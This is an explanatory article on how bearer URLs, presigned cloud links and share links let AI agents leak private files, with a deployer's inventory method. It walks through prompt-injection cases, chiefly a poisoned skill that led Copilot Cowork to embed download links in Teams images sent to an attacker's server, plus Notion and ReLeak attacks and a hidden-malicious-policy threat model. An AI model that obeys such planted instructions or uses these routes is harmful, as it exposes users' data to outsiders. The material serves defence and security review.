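# Bearer URLs and share links as a way for data to leave AI agents

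## How a link can carry access, and how an agent can leak data through one

A bearer URL is a web address that opens a private file or page for anyone who has it, with no login. The address contains a long random string. If the string is valid, the service sends the file to whoever asked. The link in a password-reset email is a bearer URL, and so is the link a document service creates when someone picks "anyone with the link". Web standards documents call these links "capability URLs".

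Bearer URLs matter more now that companies let AI agents read their files. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as file search, messaging and code execution. If an agent can read private files and can also create or obtain bearer URLs for them, it can leak the files without sending them itself. It only has to pass on a URL, which an outsider can use to download the files from the storage service.

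### An address that works as a key

A bearer URL both identifies a page and grants access to it, so someone who copies the URL can open the page. With an ordinary private page, the address only identifies the page, and a password or a cookie (a small token that the browser keeps after login) identifies the visitor. Someone who copies that address out of a colleague's email gets a login screen.

The word "bearer" comes from login protocols. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use. A presigned or signed URL is a bearer URL to a stored file, with a cryptographic signature that protects its permissions and expiry. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes these URLs as bearer tokens and says they are limited to the permissions of the user who created them. So a link that an agent signs can give access to anything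 the agent can access.

Microsoft's file services, OneDrive and SharePoint, offer both links that work without sign-in and links that require it. Microsoft describes an "Anyone" link as a "transferable, revocable secret key". People who use it do not sign in, so an outsider who finds the link can open the file, and nobody can audit that access. A "People in your organization" link can also be forwarded, but it works only for members of the organisation who sign in. A "Specific people" link works only for the people the sender named, who must also sign in.

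Attackers can't practically guess the string in a link if the service generated it properly. Jeni Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs* recommends at least 120 random bits, which gives about 1.3 × 10³⁶ possible strings. If a service had a billion live links and an attacker tried a billion addresses every second, finding the first working link would still take around 40 billion years on average. Bearer URLs nearly always fail because a person or program passes on a copy.

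People accept that risk because the links are useful. A site that stores passwords safely cannot recover a forgotten one, so it emails the user a link that lets whoever opens it set a new password. The link can stop working after one use. Doodle, a scheduling site, uses links to let people answer a poll without opening an account. Flickr's guest passes let people view private photographs without one.

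Delegation is the other major reason to use bearer URLs. Tennison gives the example of someone arranging a meeting between several organisations without knowing who should come from each. With accounts, the organiser would have to collect all the names first. With a bearer URL, the organiser can send the link to one contact per organisation and let the contacts pass it on. This works because the link gives access to anyone who receives it, which is also why a leaked link is dangerous.

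### The W3C guidance and the dispute of 2014

Tennison wrote her guidance for the Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a panel that advises the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) on the web's overall design. The first public draft, W3C's *Capability URLs*, came out in February 2014. It advised that capability URLs "should not be the default choice" for a web application and rated the risk of exposure as very high. The group then asked for public comments in W3C's *Capability URLs: We Need Your Feedback*, which cited a recent case where leaked links had made confidential files on document-sharing services visible to third parties.

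The guidance traces the trouble to ordinary software that has no reason to treat an address as secret:

- Addresses sit in plain view in the browser bar, and in plain text in server logs and browser histories.
- When a page loads an image or script from another site, the browser may report the page's own address to that site, in what is known as the Referer header.
- Third-party scripts on the page can read the address directly.
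- Some browsers send visited addresses to their maker to check for phishing, and link shorteners and email providers see whatever passes through them.

Search engines can pick up links from any of these. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) cites evidence that search engines could find links to shared ChatGPT conversations, and notes that deleting a conversation from one's history did not remove its public link. Revoking a leaked link also cuts off the other people it was shared with, unless the owner made a separate link for each recipient.

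On the TAG's mailing list, John Kemp (2014) questioned the draft's tone. He asked why the web's foremost architectural body seemed so opposed to capability URLs, which he found better suited to the web than passwords and access lists. Anne van Kesteren (2014) answered that they "leak like crazy" unless the developer is careful. For example, he said, a site that loads a common script library from Google's servers exposes all its secrets to Google. Kemp replied that one could say much the same of passwords and cookies.

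The fullest objection came from Noah Mendelsohn (2014), who had argued the point in earlier TAG discussions. He allowed that it is sometimes reasonable to gamble on an address staying secret. But the web is not designed to keep addresses secret, and he feared that relying on their secrecy would put browsers, proxies and logging software under growing pressure to protect it, even though no specification required them to.

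He also compared URLs to Unix file handles, which are a kind of capability too. The operating system creates every handle and controls what happens to it, but a URL is just a string that anyone can copy and that servers all over the world write into logs.

Rob Meijer (2014) replied within hours that capability URLs could be fixed, whereas the flaws in passwords, cookies and access lists looked fundamental. His main fix was to put the secret in the fragment, the part of an address after the # sign. Browsers do not send the fragment to servers, so the secret would stay out of proxies and server logs. In a second message, Meijer (2014) argued that a login gives a program everything the account can do, while a link can give it read-only access to a single folder. This is probably the best argument on his side. He also doubted that links should always expire, since renewing a link with narrow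 access may mean using a much more powerful credential.

Meijer conceded, on the Unix comparison, that capabilities that are only strings are inherently much less secure than capabilities a system controls. The two men drew different conclusions from this about what developers should do by default.

Jonathan Rees (2014) thought it was no longer worth debating whether unguessable addresses should be used to grant access. The TAG had argued about this in 2009 and 2010 and reached a stalemate. "The ship has sailed," he wrote, because people were making such addresses every day and telling them to stop would have no effect. He thought it might do some good to describe the risks and what has to be true for a link to be safe.

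According to the minutes in W3C's *Technical Architecture Group F2F Meeting* (2014), Mendelsohn attended as a guest in July, liked the direction of the revised draft, and agreed to describe the risks in more detail. In September, Mendelsohn (2014) sent in concrete scenarios, and the TAG's final guidance includes two that match his description. In one, an author emails a link to a friend and assumes that only she can use it, but copies of the message remain in mail queues and unencrypted backups. In the other, a password-reset link expires after 15 minutes. That limit is enough for many sites, but a motivated attacker who intercepts the message could still use the link before it expires.

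The final text drops the sentence about the default choice. It says the risk of exposure can be "quite high" without safeguards, where an earlier version said "very high". It also includes a figure for randomness, added after Jacob Hoffman-Andrews (2014) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for a minimum number of bits.

Agents mostly strengthen Mendelsohn's side of this argument. Putting the secret in the URL fragment keeps it away from servers while a person browses, but doesn't help once an agent has the complete address as text, because agents routinely copy text into emails, documents and tool calls. A bearer URL still opens the file after being copied into an email, unlike a Unix handle, which would be a meaningless number there.

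Some capability designers have come to a similar view. In *Bearer URIs RFC*, Thierry (2026) asked a mailing list for comments on a new format for such addresses. Alan Karp, who had taken part in the 2014 discussion, replied that his task force on AI agent safety had ruled out bearer tokens altogether because they leak. He added that too many systems log information they have explicit instructions not to log. Meijer's point about narrow delegation still holds, though, because leaking a read-only link to one file exposes much less than leaking access to a whole account.

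### How an agent comes to act for a stranger

An agent can leak a link through carelessness, as a person can, or because an attacker makes it do so through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Simon Willison, who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that this works because the user's request, the web page and the incoming email all reach the model as one sequence of text, and models cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority.

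Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for when this becomes dangerous. An agent is exposed to data theft if it combines

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written, and
- a way to communicate with the outside.

Most useful office agents can read private data, take in text from outsiders, and send data out. An attacker who gets text in front of such an agent can have it fetch the data and send it out. Willison is scathing about products that claim to catch 95% of injection attempts, because attackers can keep rephrasing and 95% is a failing grade in web security. In September 2025, Bruce Schneier wrote in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* that no existing agent was secure against these attacks. In May 2026, Willison's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* still called preventing exfiltration,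 the movement of data to someone not entitled to it, the biggest challenge in agent design. Nobody can promise that a model will ignore a planted instruction, so it is safest for deployers to assume that some will get through and to consider what the agent could then do.

The attack Schneier describes is a useful baseline. Hidden text in a PDF led the agent in Notion, a note-taking service, to read a client list, write its contents into a web address, and look up that address with its search tool. The attacker's server only had to record the request to collect the data. The length of an address limits how much data can be sent this way at once.

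### Why a share tool counts as outside communication

Suppose an agent writes a weekly report for a company's managers. It can read the finance folder, which holds 4 GB of spreadsheets, contracts and supplier invoices. It can also create share links, so that the report can point to the underlying files, and it emails the finished report. Someone checking this agent against the trifecta would find private data in the finance folder and untrusted content in the invoices, which come from outside the company. They could easily overlook the share tool as a way to send data out, because it transmits no file. It sends a short request to the company's own storage provider, which the agent has to contact anyway, and gets an address back.

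After the tool call, anyone who has the link can read the folder, whereas previously a reader needed an account with permission. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, treats this as exfiltration. Its entry *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019) includes creating anonymous sharing links and Azure's signed URLs. The entry also notes that defenders who watch for large transfers out of their network may not notice data moving between accounts at the same cloud provider.

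The leak takes three steps:

1. Creation: the link comes to exist. The agent calls the share tool, or it asks for a file's details and the service returns a pre-authenticated download link, a short-lived bearer URL, along with them. At this point no outsider has anything.
2. Delivery: the link reaches an outsider, for instance in an email or in the text of a document. Willison counts even a link that the agent shows its user to click on as a way out for stolen information.
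3. Redemption (Microsoft's word for opening a link to activate it): the outsider opens the link, and the storage service sends the files.

When the outsider uses the link, their computer connects directly to the provider's servers. This can happen after the agent has finished its run, and none of the traffic crosses the network the agent runs on. A monitor on the agent's own connections records a link request and an email, both of which are also common in normal use.

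If any one of the steps fails, so does the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with models that carry a hidden malicious policy, puts the general condition as a formula:

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

The symbol ∧ means "and". The agent must have access to a secret (S), something must trigger the malicious behaviour (T), the agent must have authority to propose or take the action (A), there must be an allowed path out (E), and an adversary must be able to receive or decode the result (R). All five conditions still apply to bearer URLs, but E splits into two paths. The link can leave the agent through a path that carries very little data, while the files leave storage through a high-capacity path that the provider already maintains for its customers.

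How narrow the first path can be is a matter of arithmetic. A strong random token has 128 bits, or 16 bytes. The usual text encoding for web addresses packs six bits into each character, so the token takes 22 characters, the length of the sample token that Thierry uses. The finance folder has 4 billion bytes:

4,000,000,000 ÷ 16 = 250,000,000

One leaked token can therefore expose data 250 million times its own size if the link covers the whole folder. The factor is still 40 million when compared with the size of a complete 100-character URL.

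The ratio matters most for slow, hidden channels that a defender might otherwise dismiss. If an attacker can get only one bit per second out of the agent, perhaps encoded in which of two harmless pages it visits, copying the folder would take about a thousand years, but copying the token would take 128 seconds. The attacker could then fill in the rest if the address follows a known pattern. Limits on how much data an agent may send protect against bulk copying of files but give almost no protection against the theft of a token.

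### Two ways it happens

In the finance example, a supplier's invoice could contain hidden instructions. An agent that reads the invoice while compiling the report could then create a link to the folder and send it where the instructions direct. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a similar attack on a commercial agent that could retrieve pre-authenticated download links and send messages to its own user without approval.

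The same folder can become just as open without an attacker. A manager asks the agent to make sure the outside auditor can see the figures behind the report. The auditor has no account and can't use a link that requires a login, so the agent completes the task with an "anyone with the link" address for the whole folder. The address is now in an email that people will forward and archive, and it reaches strangers through the ordinary routes that Tennison listed in 2014.

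The formula above does not cover this second case very well, because there is no trigger, and no adversary until somebody comes across the link. Defences against prompt injection do not help, because every instruction came from the user. A rule about permitted recipients would let the email through, because the auditor was supposed to get it. A one-week expiry does little to stop a planned theft, since the attacker can use the link within minutes of receiving it, but it would probably prevent an accidental leak, where the link may go unnoticed for months. Limits on what the agent can share help in both cases. If it can create only a login-protected link to the one spreadsheet the auditor needs, neither the invoice nor the manager's request can lead it to expose the other 4 GB.

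## Listing every way the agent can open a file to outsiders

Taking away the finance agent's share tool may not stop it from opening files to outsiders. The agent may be able to compute a working link without contacting the storage service, or receive one whenever it looks up a file. It could also copy the file somewhere public or add an outsider's account to the folder.

The best place for a deployer to start listing these routes is the agent's credentials, meaning the keys, tokens and logins it can use. A storage service allows or refuses a request mainly based on the credential, and usually can't identify which of the agent's tools sent it.

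Listing existing links is no substitute for listing the ways the agent can open a file to outsiders. According to a reply on Microsoft's question forum, *list sas key for a storage*, Azure does not track how many signed links people have generated for a storage account, and no programming interface (API) provides the number.

### Taking the inventory

1. List every credential the agent can reach, including any that nobody meant to give it. Look in environment variables and key files, at the role a cloud machine gives to programs running on it, at tokens held by connectors to services such as Google Drive, and at any browser where someone has logged in.
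2. For each credential, write down the permissions the service has attached to it. A tool described as "search files" may use a token that can also edit and share them.
3. List the tools, and mark the general-purpose ones: a shell, a code interpreter, a browser, or anything that can send an arbitrary web request. A general-purpose tool can use a credential for anything the credential permits. Some can also publish a file with no credential at all.
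4. For each tool, and each credential it can reach, ask whether the agent could
   - compute a signed URL,
   - ask a service to create a share link,
   - receive a link that needs no login in the response to an ordinary read,
   - put a copy of the file somewhere public, or
   - give an outside account access.
5. For every yes, record the permission needed, whether the agent has to call a service, who can use the result, how long it lasts and how much it opens.
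6. Try each route with a harmless test file, using the agent's own credentials. Then open the result from a computer outside the company with no login.

What the agent can do in SharePoint depends on which tools can reach the credentials. If a connector on a separate server holds the SharePoint token, the agent's shell can't read it, and the agent can do only what the connector offers. If the token is in an environment variable on the agent's own machine, the agent can use the shell to call any SharePoint function the token allows.

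For the finance agent, suppose the folder is in SharePoint and the company keeps a nightly copy in Amazon S3, Amazon's file storage service. The agent runs on an Amazon virtual machine, where it uses a shell to do calculations on the S3 copy. It has a Microsoft token that can read and edit files, because it saves its weekly report to SharePoint. It also has a GitHub token, because the report templates are in a code repository.

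### How a program computes an S3 presigned URL

A presigned URL is the ordinary address of a stored file with some extra fields on the end. AWS's *Authenticating Requests* lists them:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| X-Amz-Algorithm | The signing method |
| X-Amz-Credential | The public ID of the signer's access key, with the date, region and service the signature is for |
| X-Amz-Date | The time from which the link is valid |
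| X-Amz-Expires | The lifetime in seconds, from 1 to 604,800 (seven days) |
| X-Amz-SignedHeaders | The request headers that the signature covers, which must include the host name |
| X-Amz-Security-Token | An extra token, needed only if the signer's credentials are temporary |
| X-Amz-Signature | The signature, as 64 hexadecimal characters |

To make the signature, the program first puts the request it is authorising into a fixed text format. This text includes the method (GET for a download), the file's path, the host name and every field in the table except the signature. The program reduces the text to a 256-bit fingerprint with the hash function SHA-256. It then combines the fingerprint with the algorithm name, the time, and the date, region and service. AWS calls the result the "string to sign".

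Next the program derives a signing key from the account's secret key. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can practically compute the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The program applies HMAC four times, and each result becomes the key for the next round:

```
k1          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)
k2          = HMAC(k1, region)
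k3          = HMAC(k2, "s3")
signing key = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")

signature   = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
```

The signing key works only for S3, in one region and for one date. The program uses it to compute a final HMAC over the string to sign, then adds the resulting signature to the URL.

When someone opens the link, S3 repeats the calculation from the fields in the address and compares signatures. If an outsider has changed the expiry field from an hour to a week, the signatures don't match and S3 refuses the request. AWS explains that S3 also checks whether the link has expired when the request arrives, so someone who starts a large download just before the deadline can finish it. If the connection drops after the deadline, they can't restart the download.

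The link then works any number of times until it expires. A program can also sign an upload link, which lets an outsider replace a file in the bucket (S3's term for a top-level container). If the agent reads from the bucket, the outsider could plant instructions in the new file.

### Why read access and a shell are enough

A program can sign the URL without contacting S3. Cloudflare's storage service, R2, uses the same signing scheme, and Cloudflare's *Presigned URLs* says that generating a link involves "no communication with R2". Amazon's command-line tool signs a URL with a single command, and the link lasts one hour by default.

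S3 therefore has no separate "share" permission that an administrator could withhold. A download link works if the signer is allowed to read the file, and the finance agent needs that access to do its job. AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) says that generating these URLs cannot be limited, because signing is a calculation that follows a published standard. AWS can only limit whether a link works when someone opens it.

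Byrne, in *Why does s3Client.generate_presigned_url not return an error*, asked why a program with no right to upload a file had still received a valid-looking upload link. An AWS expert replied that the signing happens entirely on the user's side and that S3 doesn't check access rights until someone tries the link. So a link that an agent produces during an inventory doesn't prove that the file is exposed, and the tester has to open the link to find out.

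A presigned link changes who can use the signer's permissions, and from where, unless the company has restricted where its S3 credentials or buckets work. It doesn't add permissions, and in that sense AWS is right that presigned requests "create no new access to data". In an AWS example, a service in a container signs a request and a user's personal computer sends it. Any rule about network addresses then applies to the computer's address, not the container's.

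A shell that can sign a link can usually also read the secret key. The agent could then leak the key, which would let an outsider sign links to everything the agent can read. The credentials on the finance agent's virtual machine are temporary, so an outsider would also need the matching session token. The inventory should list key leaks in a separate row, because controls on links don't cover them.

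### How long an S3 link lasts and how much it opens

The expiry field can say seven days, but a link never outlives the credentials that signed it. AWS gives these limits:

- A permanent access key can sign for the full seven days.
- If a program has taken on a role through AWS's token service, its links last an hour by default, because that is when the session ends.
- On an Amazon virtual machine, the role's credentials are typically valid for about six hours.

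WithSecure's *Pre-signed at your service* reports a test of the virtual machine case. The link worked for just over six hours and kept working after the tester terminated the machine that created it. Shutting down the finance agent would not disable its links either.

The seven-day limit runs from the date written in the URL, which the signer chooses. AWS notes that the signing method allows a future date, although S3 refuses the link until then. An agent could therefore sign a link today that starts working in three months. Temporary credentials will have expired by then, but a permanent key may still be active, so the safest entry under "longest lifetime" for a permanent key is the life of the key.

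Each presigned download link opens a single file, so if the finance folder holds 2,000 files, an outsider needs 2,000 links to get them all. If the agent can also write to a bucket, it could pack the folder into one archive and share that with a single link. A SharePoint link to the folder opens every file in it.

### Signed links at Google and Microsoft

Google Cloud's signed URLs are much the same, with the same seven-day maximum (Google Cloud, *Signed URLs*), but creating one usually requires more than read access.

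The signer is normally a service account, an account for a program instead of a person. According to Google Cloud's *V4 signing process with Cloud Storage tools*, the service account must be able to read the file, and the agent must be able to sign on the account's behalf. An agent that has the account's private key file can sign locally, as with S3. Otherwise it needs a permission called signBlob, which lets it ask Google to sign with a key that Google holds. The role for reading stored files doesn't include signBlob, so an administrator must add it before the agent can sign this way, even if the agent already runs as the service account on a Google machine.

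Links signed through signBlob may also expire early. A user in the Google developer forum thread *Does the signature method affect the expiration date of a Signed-URL* writes that these links seem to last as little as 12 hours, because Google rotates the key used to sign them. A forum post is weak evidence, so the inventory should list these links as lasting seven days unless a test shows otherwise.

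Microsoft calls its signed links shared access signatures, or SAS. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* describes three kinds.

An account SAS can open several of a storage account's services at once: blobs (Azure's word for stored objects), file shares, tables and message queues. A service SAS opens resources in only one. A program signs either kind with the storage account's key, so the agent needs that key or permission to fetch it, as Microsoft's *Create a service SAS for a blob with .NET* explains. An agent with administrative rights may not have to sign anything, because Microsoft's *Storage Accounts* documents a management call that returns an account SAS.

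A user delegation SAS depends on the signer's identity instead of the account key. The agent asks Azure for a temporary "user delegation key" and signs links with it. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* says the key can last up to seven days and sign any number of links in that time. So Azure receives one request for the key and none when the agent signs the links.

The permission to request this key, generateUserDelegationKey, is easy to miss because Microsoft includes it in Storage Blob Data Reader, a standard role for reading blobs. An agent with that role for the whole storage account can create links to everything it can read. If the role covers only one container (the equivalent of an S3 bucket), the agent needs an additional role to request the key.

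A user delegation SAS used to work only for blobs. *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues* (ellievail, 2026) announced general availability for those three services in January 2026, so an inventory from 2025 may be out of date. Microsoft has also described a version tied to one user's identity, an exception to the rule that anyone with the link can use it.

A service SAS or an account SAS seems to have no fixed maximum lifetime. Its creator has to give an expiry date but can set it years ahead. An administrator can set an upper limit for the storage account, but by default Azure logs links that exceed it, and blocks them only if the administrator chooses that option.

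| Signed link | What the agent needs, besides read access | Service call to create it | What one link can open | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 presigned URL | Nothing more | None | One file | 7 days from the date in the URL, or until the credentials expire |
| Google Cloud signed URL | A private key, or the signBlob permission | None with a private key; one with signBlob | One file | 7 days |
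| Azure user delegation SAS | Permission to request a delegation key, which the standard reader role includes | One for the key, then none | A blob, a directory or a whole container | 7 days |
| Azure service SAS | The account key, or permission to fetch it | None once the agent has the key | Resources in one storage service | No fixed maximum |
| Azure account SAS | The account key, or permission to fetch it | None once the agent has the key | Several storage services | No fixed maximum |

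Of these five, the S3 link and the user delegation SAS are the most likely to surprise a deployer, because an agent can create them with a role that looks read-only.

### Share links that a service creates on request

Document services keep their own record of who can open each file, so an agent can't compute a share link. It has to request one from the service, which can reject the request. But permission to request a link often comes with permission to edit.

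In Google Drive, a program shares a file by adding an entry to the file's access list. The entry can name a person, a group, a company's domain or "anyone". People who can edit a file can normally share it too, unless the owner has turned that off. Sharing usually doesn't change the file's address, so if the agent adds "anyone" to the list, copies of the address in old emails and chat messages also start to work without a login.

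OneDrive and SharePoint create a new address for each link. Programs request links through Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365, and need only a token that can edit files. The request can specify the audience. If it doesn't, the service uses the organisation's default, so the same tool call can produce a company-only link at one firm and a public one at another. The finance agent needs edit access to save its report, and that access also lets it request an "Anyone" link to the folder.

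Dropbox separates the permissions more cleanly. An app needs one to read files and another to create shared links, so a deployer can grant only the first. If an app has the sharing permission, the links it creates are open to anyone by default, unless the account or team has a stricter setting.

Slack normally shows a file only to people logged in to the workspace. An app with a user's token that has permission to write files can request a public link to a file, which works until someone revokes the link.

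In Notion, a user can publish a page from the share menu, which makes that page and the pages beneath it public on the web. An agent that controls a logged-in browser can use the same menu, even if its API token doesn't allow publishing. The first step of the inventory therefore includes browser sessions.

An agent can also expose a file without creating a new link. If a SharePoint or Drive folder already has a public link, any file the agent saves there normally becomes public too, though the action looks like an ordinary save. An agent that can search a mailbox may also find working links that colleagues sent each other months ago, and it can pass those on.

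### Links that arrive when the agent reads a file

When a program asks Microsoft Graph for the details of a file in OneDrive or SharePoint, the response normally includes a pre-authenticated download link, which lets the program fetch the file directly from storage. The program needs only read access to get the link. If it lists a folder, it gets a link for each file. PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork used such links.

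These links last about an hour at most. Other services also issue temporary links. A Dropbox app with read permission can request one that lasts four hours, and Notion's API returns one-hour links to the files attached to a page.

A less obvious case is GetFunction, a call in Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs. The call looks up a program's details, but AWS explains that it also returns a presigned URL for downloading the code. The link currently lasts ten minutes, though AWS doesn't commit to keeping it that way. Lambda signs the link itself instead of using the caller's credentials, so a company rule that the agent's credentials work only from the office network doesn't apply to the link. AWS's guide tells security engineers to concentrate on this situation, where a service signs with credentials other than the user's.

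To find these links, a deployer has to look at the raw responses from the agent's tools. One connector to a SharePoint folder may remove the download link before the model sees the response, while another connector to the same folder may pass everything through. If the agent has a shell and can reach the token, removing the link doesn't help, because the agent can call Graph directly.

### Public copies and outside accounts

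An agent can also publish a copy of a file, for example on GitHub. If it can write to a public repository, it can add the file there. It can also create a "secret" gist, a small page for sharing text or code. GitHub leaves secret gists out of search, but anyone with the address can read one, so the address is a bearer URL. An agent with administrative rights could make a private repository public, which would also expose old versions of its files.

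Paste sites let anyone post text and get a URL for it, often without an account. The agent needs only a tool that can send web requests, so a reviewer who checked only credentials would miss this route. Because the agent has to send the data to the paste site, a limit on uploads to unfamiliar sites could catch the transfer.

The agent can avoid that limit by telling the storage provider to copy files from a private bucket to a public one. The data then moves inside the provider's network without passing through the agent's machine.

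Published apps are harder to assess, because what they expose can change later. Google Apps Script, for example, lets a user publish a small web app that runs with the owner's permissions and accepts any visitor. If an agent publishes an app that displays a spreadsheet, visitors see the current figures each time they load the app. A coding agent can cause the same problem by putting a test version of a website online if that version connects to real data.

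Finally, an agent can give access directly to an outside account. It might invite an external email address to a SharePoint folder, add a guest to a Slack channel, or write a rule that lets another company's AWS account read a bucket. It could also add the outsider to a group that already has access, which doesn't change the folder's sharing settings.

These grants require the outsider to log in, so they aren't bearer links. The login helps against accidental forwarding, but an attacker can still gain access by registering an account and getting the agent to invite it. A grant on a folder usually also covers files added later.

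### The finance agent's routes

In this deployment, removing the share tool would not close any of the routes below if the shell can reach the agent's tokens. Making the Microsoft token read-only would close three of them: the SharePoint share link, the save into a shared folder and the invitation. It would also stop the agent from saving its report to SharePoint. The agent would still get pre-authenticated download links and could still sign links to the copy in S3.

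| Route | Permission needed | Service call made? | Default audience | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presigned URL to a file in the S3 copy | Read the file, run code | No | Anyone with the link | About 6 hours with the machine's role; with a permanent key, the life of the key |
| The agent's own AWS credentials | Run code on the machine | No call to S3 | Anyone who has them | About 6 hours |
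| SharePoint share link | Edit files | Yes | The organisation's default, which may be "Anyone" | Until someone removes it, unless it has an expiry date |
| Pre-authenticated download link from Microsoft Graph | Read files | Yes, an ordinary read | Anyone with the link | About an hour |
| Saving a file in a folder that already has a public link | Edit files | Yes, an ordinary save | Anyone with the folder's link | As long as the folder's link works |
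| Invitation to an outside account | Edit files | Yes | The invited account | Until someone removes it, unless it has an expiry date |
| Secret gist | A GitHub token that can create gists | Yes | Anyone with the link | Until someone deletes it |
| File in a public GitHub repository | A GitHub token that can write to the repository | Yes | Everyone | Until someone deletes it from the repository's history; other people's copies may remain |
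| Paste site | Web access, often with no account | Yes, to an outside site | Usually anyone with the link | Depends on the site |

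## Checking how a link could reach an attacker

A working link does harm only when a copy gets outside the company, so a deployer who has listed the links an agent can create or obtain also needs to know where the agent's output goes.

An outsider can get a link without being on an email's recipient list. Suppose the agent emails a manager a report with an image in it. The manager's mail program may fetch the image from whatever server the image's web address specifies. That address can also contain extra text, called a parameter, which the server receives with the request. If the agent has put a stolen link in the parameter, the server's owner gets the link when the mail program fetches the image.

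### Tracing the agent's output

1. List everything the agent can write or request. Besides messages and files, this includes calendar invitations, comments, support tickets, search queries and the web addresses it fetches.
2. For each output, find out who can read it. Count guests in a chat channel, members of a mailing list, and anyone who holds a link to the folder where the agent saves its files.
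3. Find out which programs display or process the output, and whether they contact outside servers when they do. Mail programs load images, chat apps fetch previews, and some security scanners open links to check them. Test the web, desktop and phone versions separately.
4. Follow the copies. A ticket system may show comments as plain text but also email them to subscribers, whose mail programs load images.
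5. Write down what has to happen before an outsider gets the link. If the agent fetches an address itself, nothing more has to happen. An image may load only when someone opens the message, and an ordinary link needs a click. Note whether a person must approve the output first, and whether that holds for every recipient.
6. Have the agent send a made-up token through each route to a server the company controls. The server's log will show what arrived and which program sent it.

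The third step treats each version of a product separately because vendors sometimes protect one and miss another. Security researcher Johann Rehberger gives an example in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, on his blog Embrace The Red. In December 2023, OpenAI began checking which addresses ChatGPT could safely load, but left the check out of the macOS and iOS apps.

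A deployer checking Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, can start with *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) by the security firm PromptArmor. The paper lists the obvious outputs, such as email and Teams messages, and some that a reviewer could miss. For example, Cowork can edit calendar invitations and show the user interactive cards whose buttons submit data to an outside server.

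The finance agent has fewer outputs:

| Output | Who could get a link from it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly report by email | The recipients, and anyone they forward it to | Someone reads the email |
| Image in that email | The owner of the server that hosts the image | Someone opens the email in a program that loads images |
| Report saved in SharePoint | Anyone who can open the folder | Someone opens the file |
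| File or comment in a public GitHub repository | Everyone | Nothing |
| Web request from the shell | The owner of the server it contacts | Nothing |

A rule that lets the agent email only the company's managers would restrict who gets the report, but not which servers the managers' mail programs contact.

### The Copilot Cowork test

In May 2026, PromptArmor published a test in which Cowork leaked files through a message to its own user. Cowork can read almost anything in Microsoft 365 that its user can read. The attack went as follows:

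1. The user had files with financial and personal data in OneDrive or SharePoint.
2. The user uploaded a skill that contained an attacker's instructions. A skill is a text file that tells Cowork how to do a certain kind of task, and people often find skills online. Five of this file's 81 lines were malicious, and they were about as long as the lines around them.
3. The user asked Cowork to review what they had worked on that week, and Cowork loaded the skill.
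4. The malicious lines claimed that a service could make document previews for the review. To use this service, Cowork obtained a pre-authenticated download link for each file and put the links into image addresses on the attacker's server. It then posted the review, with the images, as a Teams message to the user.
5. The user opened the message. Teams requested the images and in doing so sent the links to the attacker, who could download the files.

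The attack worked in all five trials. The user's exact wording didn't matter, as long as Cowork loaded the skill. PromptArmor first used the automatic setting, which switches between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same instructions also worked on Opus 4.7 alone. Opus, the more capable model, leaked more because it searched more thoroughly for recent work and added every document from that week's Cowork sessions.

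The user had little chance of noticing in time, because Cowork's activity log listed the Teams action but didn't show the message's content, even when the user clicked on the entry. By the time the user could read the message in Teams, the images were already loading.

Microsoft's documentation said that Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. PromptArmor found that Cowork didn't ask when the recipient was the active user, and that users had no setting to change this. In June, after the disclosure, Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork still called approval the "primary safety mechanism" and mentioned no exception for messages to oneself. Such a message can leak data if the program that displays it can contact other servers, so approval designs have to account for this. The exception probably seemed harmless because the user is the only recipient.

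Cowork can also run a prompt on a schedule, with nobody watching. A weekly review is an obvious task to schedule, and PromptArmor warns that a poisoned skill could then take effect on every run. The links expire after an hour, which may reduce the damage somewhat. If Cowork posts its review at six in the morning and the user opens Teams at nine, the links should have expired. An attacker would still have another chance the next week, with newer files.

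PromptArmor attributes the attack to Cowork's design rather than to a single bug that could be patched. It suggests blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links but also restricts how people can use the files.

Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly to this attack. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that Microsoft confirmed in August that it had mitigated a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox. On its support page for the personal version of Cowork, Microsoft warns that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and tells users to monitor the results closely. In the PromptArmor test, monitoring the results closely would have meant opening the message that leaked the files.

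In November, *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) reported on a conference talk about poisoned skills. The talk is evidence about how instructions get into Cowork, but it doesn't show whether images in Teams messages can still leak links.

Microsoft has closed similar routes elsewhere in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In December 2026 the security firm Cato published three attacks under the name ReLeak, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The attacker only had to send an email, which the victim didn't need to open because Copilot retrieved it while handling an ordinary request. Data then left through an image address, a saved file link or code. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November. A trace of an agent's output therefore goes out of date as the vendor changes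 the product, since those changes can close routes or open new ones.

### Link previews in chat apps

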